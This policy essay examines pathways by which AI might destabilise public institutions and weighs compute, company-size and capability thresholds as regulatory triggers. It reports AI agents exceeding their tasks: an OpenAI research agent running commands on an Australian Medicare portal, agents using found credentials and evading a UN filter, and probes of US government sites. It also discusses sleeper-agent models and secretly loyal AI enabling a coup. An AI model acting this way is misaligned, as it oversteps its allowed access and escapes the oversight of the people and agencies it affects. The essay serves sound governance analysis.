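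The evidence that AI changed this decision is weaker than it appears from the numbers. Planning Magazine says only that an AI platform "may have helped" to generate the emails, and an organised campaign could have sent thousands of form letters without AI. The agency still reached a decision, though it may have lost an accurate picture of public opinion. The working definition would cover that loss only if a law named gauging public opinion as one of the agency's functions.

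People can cause the same overload without AI, but it takes far more of them. After the 2020 US election, activists sent local offices so many public records requests that Maricopa County, Arizona, had to move staff from running elections to finding documents.

### False references in official documents

False information can enter an institution through its own staff. For example, an official may ask a chatbot to summarise the research on a subject, and the model may invent a plausible study, which the official cites without checking that it exists. If no reviewer notices, the invented study gains the authority of a government document, and other offices may rely on it.

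*The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* (George, 2026) describes three cases between May 2025 and April 2026. Journalists found that at least 6 of the 67 academic citations in South Africa's draft national AI policy referred to invented work. A US government report on children's health cited studies that do not exist, and the Washington Post found a marker left by OpenAI's software in dozens of its footnotes. By one count, 26 of the 492 footnotes in a report from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, were incorrect, although some may have been ordinary mistakes. AI Incident Database's *General public of Australia* lists a similar allegation about a report by the consultancy Deloitte for the Australian government.

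These cases leave little doubt that invented references reach official documents, but they are weak evidence of damage to institutions. South Africa withdrew its draft, ENISA corrected some of its links, and George names no policy that a government adopted because of an invented study. In the nearest example, an American court issued a binding order that relied on non-existent cases, and an appeals court then vacated it through the ordinary legal process.

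The known cases may be unrepresentative because they involve documents that outsiders could read and check. A secret threat assessment has few readers, and officials may act on it before anyone finds a mistake. George is right to worry more about secret assessments, though she knows of no public case in which AI-generated citations undermined a nuclear assessment.

Better models may not solve the problem by themselves. In the studies she cites, GPT-3.5 invented 55 per cent of its citations, GPT-4 invented 18 per cent, and the later GPT-4o invented about a fifth. The GPT-4 and GPT-4o figures come from different tests, so they are not directly comparable, and all three models are now old. GPT-4o did worse on specialised subjects, where officials are also least likely to spot an invented citation. The office that publishes a document can automate much of the work of checking that its references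 exist, so for this failure, a check by that office would probably achieve more than a check on the model.

### Elections and the Romanian case

AI could disrupt an election by changing how people vote, by keeping them from voting, or by giving the losing side a reason to reject the result. In January 2024 an estimated 25,000 voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI-generated copy of President Biden's voice urged them to save their vote for November. Investigators in several states had to trace the source. The primary went ahead, and nobody seriously disputed its result.

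Romania's 2024 presidential election did fail under the working definition. It lost its function because it did not produce a winner in time to take office. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom few had expected to do well, won the first round in November. Intelligence documents that the president then declassified described a coordinated TikTok campaign that used networks of accounts and paid influencers. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on 6 December, two days before the run-off. The sitting president's term expired that month, but the country had to vote again and did not elect a successor until May 2025.

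AI's part in this is much less clear. The court's ruling mentioned the non-transparent use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence, and some commentators blamed synthetic media. But a campaign can pay influencers and coordinate accounts without generative AI. It is fair to call AI central if the term includes TikTok's recommendation algorithm, but there is little public evidence that chatbots or deepfakes were involved. Nobody has shown how many votes the campaign changed.

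Researchers who looked for an effect of generative AI on other elections in 2024 found little. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan concluded that half of the 78 political uses of AI they examined were not deceptive, and that content like the deceptive half could have been made cheaply without AI. In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argue that forecasts of AI-driven election chaos were exaggerated, partly because people's votes are hard to change by any method.

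Older research supports them. A classic study of the 1940 US presidential election found that the media mainly strengthened views voters already held, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues acknowledge that the media have usually had a modest effect on political opinions. But they think chatbots could be different because a chatbot can answer one person's particular doubts, as a friend would. Controlled tests do find AI persuasive, though they measure changes in stated opinions rather than votes. The findings from 2024 are also limited, because they concern models that are now well behind the best and so cannot rule out a larger effect in later elections.

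The sceptics' evidence is also about whether AI changes votes, which is a narrower question than whether it destabilises institutions. An election can fail even if AI changes no votes, provided that enough people, or the judges of a constitutional court, believe that manipulation decided it. In Romania, a court's annulment stopped the process, whether the judges overreacted, as critics think, or saved the election, as supporters think.

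Tracing such a campaign to one AI system would be as hard as tracing a flood of lawsuits. OpenAI's February 2026 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, describes operators who combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use different models at different stages. However, a company's report on misuse covers only what the company detected.

### Intrusion into government computers

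An intruder can stop an agency's services, alter its records or read its files. Only the first two directly prevent the agency from doing its work, and the confirmed government cases so far mostly involve reading files.

The most serious of these incidents happened in Australia. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, OpenAI was using an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent found that the portal's public reporting page would carry out instructions without requiring an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created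 a small test file on the server.

OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August but did not email the agency that runs Medicare until 10 September. Agency staff saw the message the next day and took the portal offline on 15 September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The data it obtained included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor". The portal mainly served researchers and patients' claims did not depend on it, so Medicare kept functioning.

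The weak defences are more worrying than the damage. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the breach was "not super-sophisticated". He also agreed that the agency might never have discovered it without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Nobody had directed the agent to attack anything. It was not a product on sale, so a law requiring a check only before public release would not have covered it.

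OpenAI's agents also visited several US government websites in unexpected ways, with incidents that differed greatly in seriousness. The agents read public information on two sites of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. An agent used a developer's credentials it had found online to get Census Bureau data, which was also public, according to Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up*. The evaluation group Transluce found that an agent, apparently from OpenAI, had tried a simple hack on the Department of Education's civil rights website. The hack failed, and the department found no effect on its site or databases.

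According to WVIA's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026), Transluce reported further activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce departments and at websites in five states, but could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI. Agencies would face the same difficulty if an AI agent were to stop a service, because they would need to know whose agent it was before anyone could apply a legal duty to its developer.

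Similar incidents have occurred outside national governments. Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury (2026) report in *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* that OpenAI agents accessed a UN data hub more than 16,000 times, evading a filter that blocked them. They also report that an open-source tool for testing computer security exposed data on more than 65,000 people at South Korean financial institutions. This seriously harmed those people, but the paper does not report that it stopped any payments. OpenAI's chief executive has called the July intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face the most severe event his company has found.

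Developers and governments have confirmed enough of these incidents to show that agents can get into poorly defended public systems. The same sources supplied much of the evidence that the damage was limited, and OpenAI's own review is a major part of it. None of the cases shows an agent disabling a benefits system or a court registry. An agent that can run instructions on a server might be able to do more than read files, but how much more would depend on the server and its connections to others.

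### Losing the people who could take over

The fifth pathway is slow and needs no attacker. An essay in Social Europe describes how it might happen. AI helps an office produce the same number of reports with fewer people. Managers cut junior posts first because AI can most easily match that work, but future experts learn their judgement in those posts. Years later the office still produces its reports, but few of its staff could recognise a bad one or write a good one without help.

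The early steps of the argument are plausible. In a British trial with 20,000 civil servants, an AI assistant saved each of them about 26 minutes a day, which gives a finance ministry an obvious reason to reduce staff. But the trial did not measure whether anyone lost expertise, and the essay gives no example of a public agency that failed in this way. If the argument is right, the usual statistics would not reveal the problem because they measure output, so the argument is hard to confirm or refute.

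The essay therefore proposes a "dependency index", based on regular tests like the one in which the benefits agency switches its system off for a day. Almost no institution records one. A wide gap between results with and without AI matters most when no substitute system is ready, or when the substitutes are likely to fail together.

### Seizure of power by a small group

People who want to seize power usually need many soldiers to obey them and many civil servants to keep working, so the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that very advanced AI could weaken this protection.

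A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him even when his orders are illegal. The head of an AI company might instead make its systems secretly loyal to him. They would appear to respect the law while helping to design the next generation with the same hidden loyalty, until the armed forces adopted one of them. A few people might also keep exclusive access to systems that surpass the best human experts in hacking, strategy and weapons design. They could seize power without defeating a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

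Nobody has observed a case of this pathway. Forethought says that all three routes require AI much more advanced than the systems of April 2025, and that the first two also require governments or armed forces to deploy it in important roles. Its best technical evidence is that researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them. This shows that a model could have a hidden loyalty, but it falls far short of showing that the loyalty would survive military testing or enable the model's owner to take over a country.

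Much of the disagreement is about how armed forces and rival developers would behave. Forethought expects generals to be cautious about autonomous weapons but thinks that competition with another power could rush them. It regards a single dominant AI project as the most dangerous situation, because there would be no rivals with similar systems to resist it. A sceptic can answer that both conditions are uncertain and that a leader strong enough to meet them could also abolish any safeguards. Forethought accepts that a leader could abolish many of its proposed safeguards, but argues that no one person could remove all of them and that strong safeguards may discourage an attempt.

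Definitions based on public services can also miss a coup. The new ruler might keep paying benefits on time and keep the courts deciding cases within their deadlines, but citizens would have lost the ability to replace their government. A law meant to cover coups must therefore name that function as well. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe a slower version of the same loss. Governments that live on oil revenue rather than broad taxation tend to be less accountable to their citizens, and governments that can replace human workers with AI might become less accountable too.

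### Which features of a system matter

The six pathways depend on different features of an AI system, so no single trigger quantity is likely to cover them all. The assessments below are judgements based on the cases and arguments above, and the one for elections is the least certain.

| Pathway | Needs an advanced model? | Needs wide use? | Depends on permissions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overloading | No; a free assistant was enough in Vermont | Usually, though one persistent user can burden a court | More so if agents can file documents themselves |
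| False information | No; weaker models may invent more | Yes, among officials or the public | Less than on whether a person checks the result |
| Elections | Unclear | The content needs wide distribution, but the model may have few users | Little |
| Intrusion | To some extent, depending on the target's defences | No | Yes, especially internet access and the ability to run code |
| Lost expertise | No; it only has to be good enough to replace staff | Yes, within the institution | Yes, if it takes over decisions |
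| Seizure of power | Yes, far beyond the systems of early 2025 | No; exclusive access increases the danger | Yes, especially control of weapons or government work |

A threshold based on the number of users would cover the popular assistants behind many court filings, but not the agent in the Medicare portal, which had no customers. A test of hacking ability might identify that agent, but it would not measure whether an agency could still decide claims without its software.

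Several of the pathways involve permissions, which legislators have used less than computing power as a trigger. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues propose "Institutional Safety Levels" for AI in public bodies that partly fill this gap. A court that moved from using AI for internal research memos to letting it recommend bail or sentences would automatically have to tell the people affected, keep full records of the AI's reasoning, have a human approve each recommendation, and provide a route of appeal. Higher-impact uses, such as drafting legally binding text or letting a whole population file claims automatically, would need an outside audit or approval before deployment.

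This would make the duty apply when an institution gives a system more power, even if the model has not changed. This approach would work less well for agents that exceed their instructions. OpenAI let its agent use the internet for research but did not intend it to enter the Medicare server. On a list of approved uses, the agent would have looked like a harmless research tool, so a threshold based on permissions would have to measure what an agent can technically reach.

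## Computing power and company size as triggers

Legislators usually decide which AI developers a law covers based on the computing power used to train a model, the size of the company, or both. Neither measure reflects where people use the model, which often determines whether it endangers an institution.

### Why legislators began with training compute

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that developers can estimate training compute in advance, so regulators can use it to require a risk assessment before training starts. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), compute is also typically proportional to the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) multiplied by the amount of training data, so a law needs one cut-off instead of two. The Commission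 accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability but considers it the most suitable criterion for now.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) adds that compute is physical. Large training runs need buildings full of chips and a great deal of electricity, which outsiders may notice. Governments can also restrict who buys the chips, which they cannot do with an algorithm.

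The alternatives to compute thresholds looked worse. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) rejects capability tests as the main threshold because they cannot cover every risk an advanced system might pose. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* argues that compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until government agencies can evaluate AI systems well themselves.

Critics doubt that compute is linked closely enough to risk to serve as a trigger. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports the objection that researchers have only observed that more compute produces better models, and that no scientific law guarantees it. More relevant to institutions, CERRE (2025), a European think tank, notes that the EU's AI Act began with rules about AI systems in their context of use, and that legislators added compute thresholds only after large general-purpose models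 such as those behind ChatGPT appeared.

### The thresholds and their status

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) to train it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross this threshold, and may then argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk. A lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP helps identify which models are general-purpose.

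American rules have set a threshold ten times higher than the EU's. President Biden's 2023 executive order used 10²⁶ FLOP, as Bommasani and colleagues note, until it was revoked in January 2025. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, a similar law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, define a frontier model by the same number.

EU governments were disputing the EU's computing threshold before the duties tied to it began to apply in August 2025. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, which amends a detail of a law without reopening the rest. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of the threshold among that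 year's priorities. But *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that in April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update, even though tens of models would soon pass the threshold.

Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* reports that the EU's July 2026 amendments did not delay the rules for general-purpose models. In September, *Beyond Training* (2026) still listed 10²⁵ as the computing threshold in force.

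### Counting the operations

For many language models, the European Commission accepts a simple approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, about two to process the token and about four to correct the parameters afterwards.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. A model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens takes about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the EU threshold but well under the American one. Its developer would have to train it on about 41 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

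The developer can also estimate the computation used from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, an Nvidia H100 chip has a top speed of 989 trillion operations a second and runs at half that speed. At that rate, 10,000 chips would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 23 days.

The basic formula leaves out some of the computation that makes a model more capable. The Commission wants developers who use a model to write private training data to count the computation for all of that data, including the samples they throw away. Suppose the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model used an equally large model to write 30 trillion tokens and kept the best 3 trillion as part of its 15 trillion. Writing a token takes about a third as much computation as training on one, so this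 adds 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total is 1.05 × 10²⁵, and the model crosses the EU threshold without being any larger. Critics object that much of the text developers generate never reaches a final training run.

Developers need not count safety tests or failed experiments, and their estimates need only be accurate to within 30 per cent. A developer could therefore honestly estimate 8 × 10²⁴ when the true figure is 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold.

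### How a fixed number goes out of date

Developers keep getting the same capability from less computation through better data, model designs and training methods. If efficiency improves threefold a year, matching a model trained at the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold would take about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP after three years. In a little over four years, it would take less than 10²³, the EU's line for counting as a general-purpose model. Even if efficiency only doubled each year, an equally capable model would need an eighth of the compute after three years.

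According to Ansari, the compute used to train frontier AI systems has doubled about every six months. At that pace it grows tenfold in 20 months, so models that once stood out for their compute become ordinary, and the number above a fixed compute threshold keeps rising.

Given these trends, a regulator who wants to examine only the most advanced models should raise the cut-off. Ansari reports that Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, recommend raising the EU's cut-off to 10²⁶. A regulator should lower the cut-off instead if the aim is to keep catching models that can do a particular kind of damage.

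Heim and Koessler's argument for a low cut-off applies where the potential victims adapt slowly, as courts do. Software companies may adapt faster, fixing the weaknesses that one generation of models can exploit by the time the next arrives, so it is reasonable to raise the cut-off. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls a cut-off below the frontier the most cautious option but warns of unnecessary burdens. That warning is serious if a mandatory check costs millions, because every developer of a mid-sized model would have to pay for one.

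The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act bill would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the compute threshold but not lower it. The same clause requires the official to take advances in algorithmic efficiency into account. Yet those advances are a reason to lower the threshold, because they let developers build dangerous models with less compute.

### Distillation and computation after training

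Distillation transfers some of a large model's abilities to a small one by training the small model on the large one's outputs. Under the Commission's guidelines, the small model's developer need not count the computation used to train the large "parent", but must count the computation the parent uses to generate any private data.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, one trillion of which were written by the 405-billion-parameter model. Writing the data takes about 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP and training the small model takes 7.2 × 10²³. The total is less than a sixth of the EU threshold, while training the larger model took nearly four times the threshold. The small model will not match the larger one at everything, but it might be good enough to write lawsuits or imitate an official's letters. Counting the larger model's training would put the small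 model over the threshold, but it would do the same to every small model trained on that model's output, including a harmless one that sorts emails.

Training compute also excludes inference compute, the computation a model uses to work on a task. The same model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts. *Beyond Training* finds that no existing compute threshold attaches a duty to inference, and *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues for considering inference compute alongside training compute.

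Inference compute could matter a great deal for intrusion, because an agent that makes thousands of attempts may get into a system that resisted the first hundred. It would be a poor guide to overload. A million extra lawsuits could stop a court system, but the compute used to write them would be hard to notice in a data centre's records. The 70-billion-parameter model needs about 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP to write a token, so a million lawsuits of 5,000 tokens each would take 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about a nine-thousandth of the compute used to train the model. Even if it wrote a hundred tokens of drafts and reasoning for every token it kept, the total would be about a ninetieth of its training compute.

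### Who checks the figure

Regulators can check a developer's estimate only against the developer's own records. Ansari found that neither the EU nor the United States had set up an independent technical way to confirm that a reported figure was accurate or that a company had disclosed all its training runs. The UK, which relies on voluntary testing, had none either.

Erben and colleagues discuss several remedies, including protecting whistleblowers, monitoring large computing clusters, and comparing the two ways of estimating compute. For example, a developer might report 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP based on its model's size. If its records show 20,000 H100 chips running for 60 days at half their top speed, the hardware could have performed about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, eight times as much. An inspector could then ask whether the difference went into experiments or into a second, undeclared model.

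Cloud companies' billing records could already show much of the computing power a developer uses, but one company's records do not cover the developer's own data centre or chips rented from other companies. Engineers could build chips that count their own operations. Ansari cites an estimate that developing these chips would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for them to become common enough to be useful.

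Unreported training runs are harder still to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite a project that located the facilities housing about 15 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips, although it looked only for large sites. Satellites can reliably find a data centre with around 10,000 advanced chips but may miss smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s would need nearly eight months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. If efficiency tripled every year, three years later the same site could produce an equally capable model in about nine days.

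Secret data centres are mainly a problem for international treaties. A company that wants to sell software to a ministry has customers, employees and investors who know roughly what it has built, and it risks a fine if it lies. Regulators may be able to rely on self-reported figures from such companies, at least while the cut-off is so high that only a few dozen have to report.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

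In 2025 Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that legislators should attach the duties to the largest AI developers as companies, not to individual models. One reason is that company size is a more stable trigger. A new training method can make compute a bad guide within months, but a company that spends billions on AI this year will probably do so next year. Regulating companies also avoids having to decide whether each new version of a model counts as a separate model. A duty on the company can also cover its security and its staff's use of unreleased models, which a rule about models on sale would miss.

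Most American laws and proposals now combine a test for the model with one for the company.

| Law or proposal | Test for the model | Test for the company | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | None | In force |
| SB 53 (California) | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $500 million in annual revenue | In force |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Takes effect in January 2027 |
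| FRONTIER Act, "large" tier | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, both over 36 months | Bill |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" tier | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, both over 36 months | Bill |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Over $100 million in computing costs for training | At least $500 million earned from the system in the previous year | Bill |
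| Anthropic's proposal | "Very large" models | Over $500 million a year in AI revenue or over $1 billion a year in AI research spending | Private draft |

SB 53's revenue test is easy to apply, because companies have to keep accounts anyway, and it exempts start-ups from the heavier duties. New York's legislature first defined large developers as those that had spent more than $100 million on computing, then adopted California's revenue test in negotiations with the governor. The change simplified compliance for companies that operate in both states. It also replaced a measure of a company's investment in building AI with one that counts revenue from any source.

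The proposed FRONTIER Act would place heavier duties on larger companies. According to Lori Trahan's office, any developer of a frontier model would have to publish a report on it, and those in the large tier would also need a safety framework and an annual audit. Only developers in the very large tier would have to hire an independent verification organisation. The tiers count the revenue and spending of affiliated companies, so a developer could not avoid these duties by moving its research into a subsidiary. The 36-month period would also make it hard for a company to drop out of a tier after one bad year.

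Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the two tests in the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a system slowed or shut down. The training computation must cost over $100 million at US cloud prices, and an operator that offers the system to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. If an hour on an H100 costs $2, $100 million buys about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the threshold in SB 53. As prices fall, the same sum buys more computation, so the cut-off in FLOP rises without any action by Congress. This spares officials from repeatedly updating it, but slow institutions may need the cut-off to fall.

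The earnings test makes sense for an emergency power over systems already in wide use. It would not work for a check before deployment, because a new system has earned nothing, unless the law counted earnings from earlier versions.

Anthropic's proposal, as Baker Botts describes it, covers a company that meets either of two tests, while the FRONTIER Act bill requires a company to meet all of its tests. Anthropic's proposal would cover a research laboratory that had spent $12 billion over three years and trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP but had never sold anything, because its spending alone would qualify it. The laboratory would not be a large developer under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The FRONTIER Act bill would put it in the lowest tier, below a competitor with half its research budget and a modest product, and the AI Kill Switch Act would not apply to it.

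A threshold can reasonably require revenue as well as spending, because a company with customers can pay for an audit and its failures affect more people. The bill's $50 million revenue test is also low enough that most commercial developers in the large tier's spending range would meet it. But exclusive access to a system makes it easier to seize power, so a laboratory's lack of customers is not evidence that it is safe in that respect.

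### Small companies with influential systems

Suppose a company with 40 employees downloads a free model, adapts it to decide benefit claims and sells it to agencies in 12 US states. It earns $30 million a year. Some agencies then lay off most of their claims staff. A serious fault could now delay payments to millions of people, but the company is far too small to meet any of the company tests in the table, and it has never trained a frontier model.

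The EU's compute rules would probably not cover it either. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model takes on the duties of a model developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 405-billion-parameter model, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. If the company cannot know the original figure, a fixed value applies. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* gives this value as a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk. Adapting a model to benefit claims would take a tiny fraction of either amount.

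A company like CiviClick, whose advocacy platform produced thousands of comments to California's air-quality regulator, could do its work without training a large model. A ministry that adapted a free model for its own use would have no revenue to measure.

Supporters of compute thresholds can answer that the developer of the original model would still have to assess it, so the small company would start from a model that had been checked. That helps with dangers that come from the model itself, such as skill at hacking, but not with the danger that an agency can no longer decide claims by hand, because the original developer may not know that the agency exists. The EU AI Act's separate rules for high-risk uses suit this case better, but Mondaq reports that legislators have postponed the duties for stand-alone systems to December 2027.

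### How well the two measures track harm to institutions

Training compute is most useful as a trigger where a more capable model brings a new danger. Developers would probably need very large training runs to build AI that could help a small group seize power. A better model may also break into better-defended computers. For these two dangers, a high compute threshold would at least identify the developers most likely to create them first.

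Training compute is a much worse guide to overload, false information and lost expertise, none of which requires an advanced model.

Company size tracks some of these pathways better. A company with billions in AI revenue usually has many customers, so a revenue test would cover the assistants behind much of the flood of court filings. OpenAI easily meets the revenue tests in the state laws, so a duty on the company as a whole could also have covered its agent in the Medicare portal. But revenue does not show whether a company sells a million chatbots to students or runs the claims systems of a dozen governments. An agency might need a year to replace its software and rehire its staff, whereas students can switch to another chatbot the same afternoon.

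In a check before deployment, computing power and company size are best used to decide which developers must test their models first and how much they can be asked to pay. They should not be used to exempt every developer below the threshold. A $5 million check would take 0.1 per cent of the annual revenue of a company that earns $5 billion, but a sixth of the revenue of the small company that sells claims software to 12 states. A law that covered the small company would have to provide a cheaper check or make the agencies that buy the software share the cost.

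## Tested capability as a trigger

A test can show what a particular model can do, which training compute and company size cannot. To find out whether a model could break into a payment system, an evaluator can give it a practice network to attack and see how far it gets. A law could set a capability threshold, a cut-off based on test results, and require an independent check of any system whose model exceeds it. The largest AI developers already apply such thresholds to their own models.

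### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold begins with a threat scenario, which describes who would use AI to do what and how that would cause damage. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) starts from such scenarios and asks what ability the model would need in each. Evaluators then need a test for that ability, a pass mark and a margin for error. A model that reaches the pass mark has shown a dangerous ability, so its developer would usually prefer it to fail.

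In the table below, the scenarios, abilities and tests follow Karnofsky. The pass marks and margins are invented.

| Part | Attacks on computers | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario | A state with moderate resources disables essential services | A campaign changes votes far more cheaply than its opponents can |
| Ability | Raising that state's hackers to the level of the best intelligence services | Changing more votes per dollar than advertising or canvassing |
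| Test | Hackers of middling skill use the model to attack partners who have agreed to it | Volunteers hear either the AI or a traditional campaign, at random |
| Pass mark | Half of the attacks succeed | Half the usual cost per vote |
| Margin for error | Duties begin at a quarter | Duties begin at three-quarters of the usual cost |

Tests this realistic are slow and expensive. Karnofsky calls them "limit evals", the hardest tests anyone could run in practice, and suggests designing cheaper ones around them. A model that cannot answer exam questions about network security will almost certainly fail to take over a network, so a low score on the cheap test makes the expensive one unnecessary. A high score is much weaker evidence that the model could take over a network, because many people who pass such exams could not carry out the attack.

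OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) works similarly. For automated tests, the company sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores suggesting that a model may have reached a given capability level. Slower studies, such as expert attempts to misuse the model, can follow. An internal Safety Advisory Group then judges all the evidence, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development.

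In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It tightened its controls without proof that Astra had the ability. A law could similarly require developers to tighten controls whenever they cannot rule out a dangerous capability. This would leave a margin for error but produce more false alarms than requiring proof.

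Legislators could not simply copy the rest. OpenAI's public thresholds are descriptions, such as automating attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, and experts could disagree about which agencies' computers meet that description. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the document, says it contains almost nothing about the tests themselves. OpenAI also reserves the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. A company might defend this exception as realistic about competition, but a law that included it would offer little protection, because one company's violation could loosen the duty on its rivals.

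### Which abilities the current rules cover

OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. Only cybersecurity corresponds directly to a problem that AI has already begun to cause for public institutions. A model reaches the High threshold for cybersecurity if it can automate either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of weaknesses that matter in practice. It reaches Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

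Both levels concern strong defences, which many public bodies lack. The Medicare portal that an OpenAI agent entered required no password, so a model well below High could have done the same. Agents could add to the danger even where an ordinary hacker could also get in, because a hacker has to choose a target, while thousands of agents working on unrelated tasks may each try to enter whatever systems they find.

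OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, also listed persuasion as a risk category, along with cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. OpenAI removed it in the April 2025 version, arguing that many of the problems of AI persuasion need society-wide solutions and that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm. That definition requires the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI said it would instead rely on rules for its models' behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

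Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, described it as part of a wider downgrading of key risks. OpenAI's reasoning is consistent with its definition, since a manipulated election might kill nobody and cause no traceable economic loss. For anyone concerned with institutions, the problem is the definition itself, which leaves out election manipulation for the same reason that California's SB 53 does and sets much higher thresholds for harm.

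Karnofsky faced the same difficulty and reached the opposite conclusion. He accepts that damage to an election's legitimacy is hard to quantify, but thinks it could plausibly be serious enough to justify a threshold. He also points out that if developers forbid political persuasion, the groups that benefit most from a persuasive model will be those willing to break the rules or steal the model. In some cases, he suggests, the best response might be to let everyone use the model, although that could make it easier for rich campaigns to buy influence.

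OpenAI's published rules began covering persuasion again in May 2026 because the law required it. Harmful manipulation is one of the four risks that the EU's Code of Practice specifies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with the Code and with SB 53, therefore includes election interference and influence operations. It divides hacking ability into three tiers but sets none for manipulation, so there is still no manipulation score that would delay a release. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

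Google DeepMind went further in September 2025, when it added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches this level if people could misuse the model to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a likely result. The framework also has a level for cyberattacks. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic set thresholds for weapons and AI research, promised to study cyber operations, and left out persuasion because experts did not yet understand it well enough. Anthropic rewrote that policy in February 2026 around safety roadmaps and risk reports.

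These documents will keep changing. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a revision. If a law referred to "the developer's own thresholds", its requirements would change whenever the developer revised those thresholds, possibly overnight.

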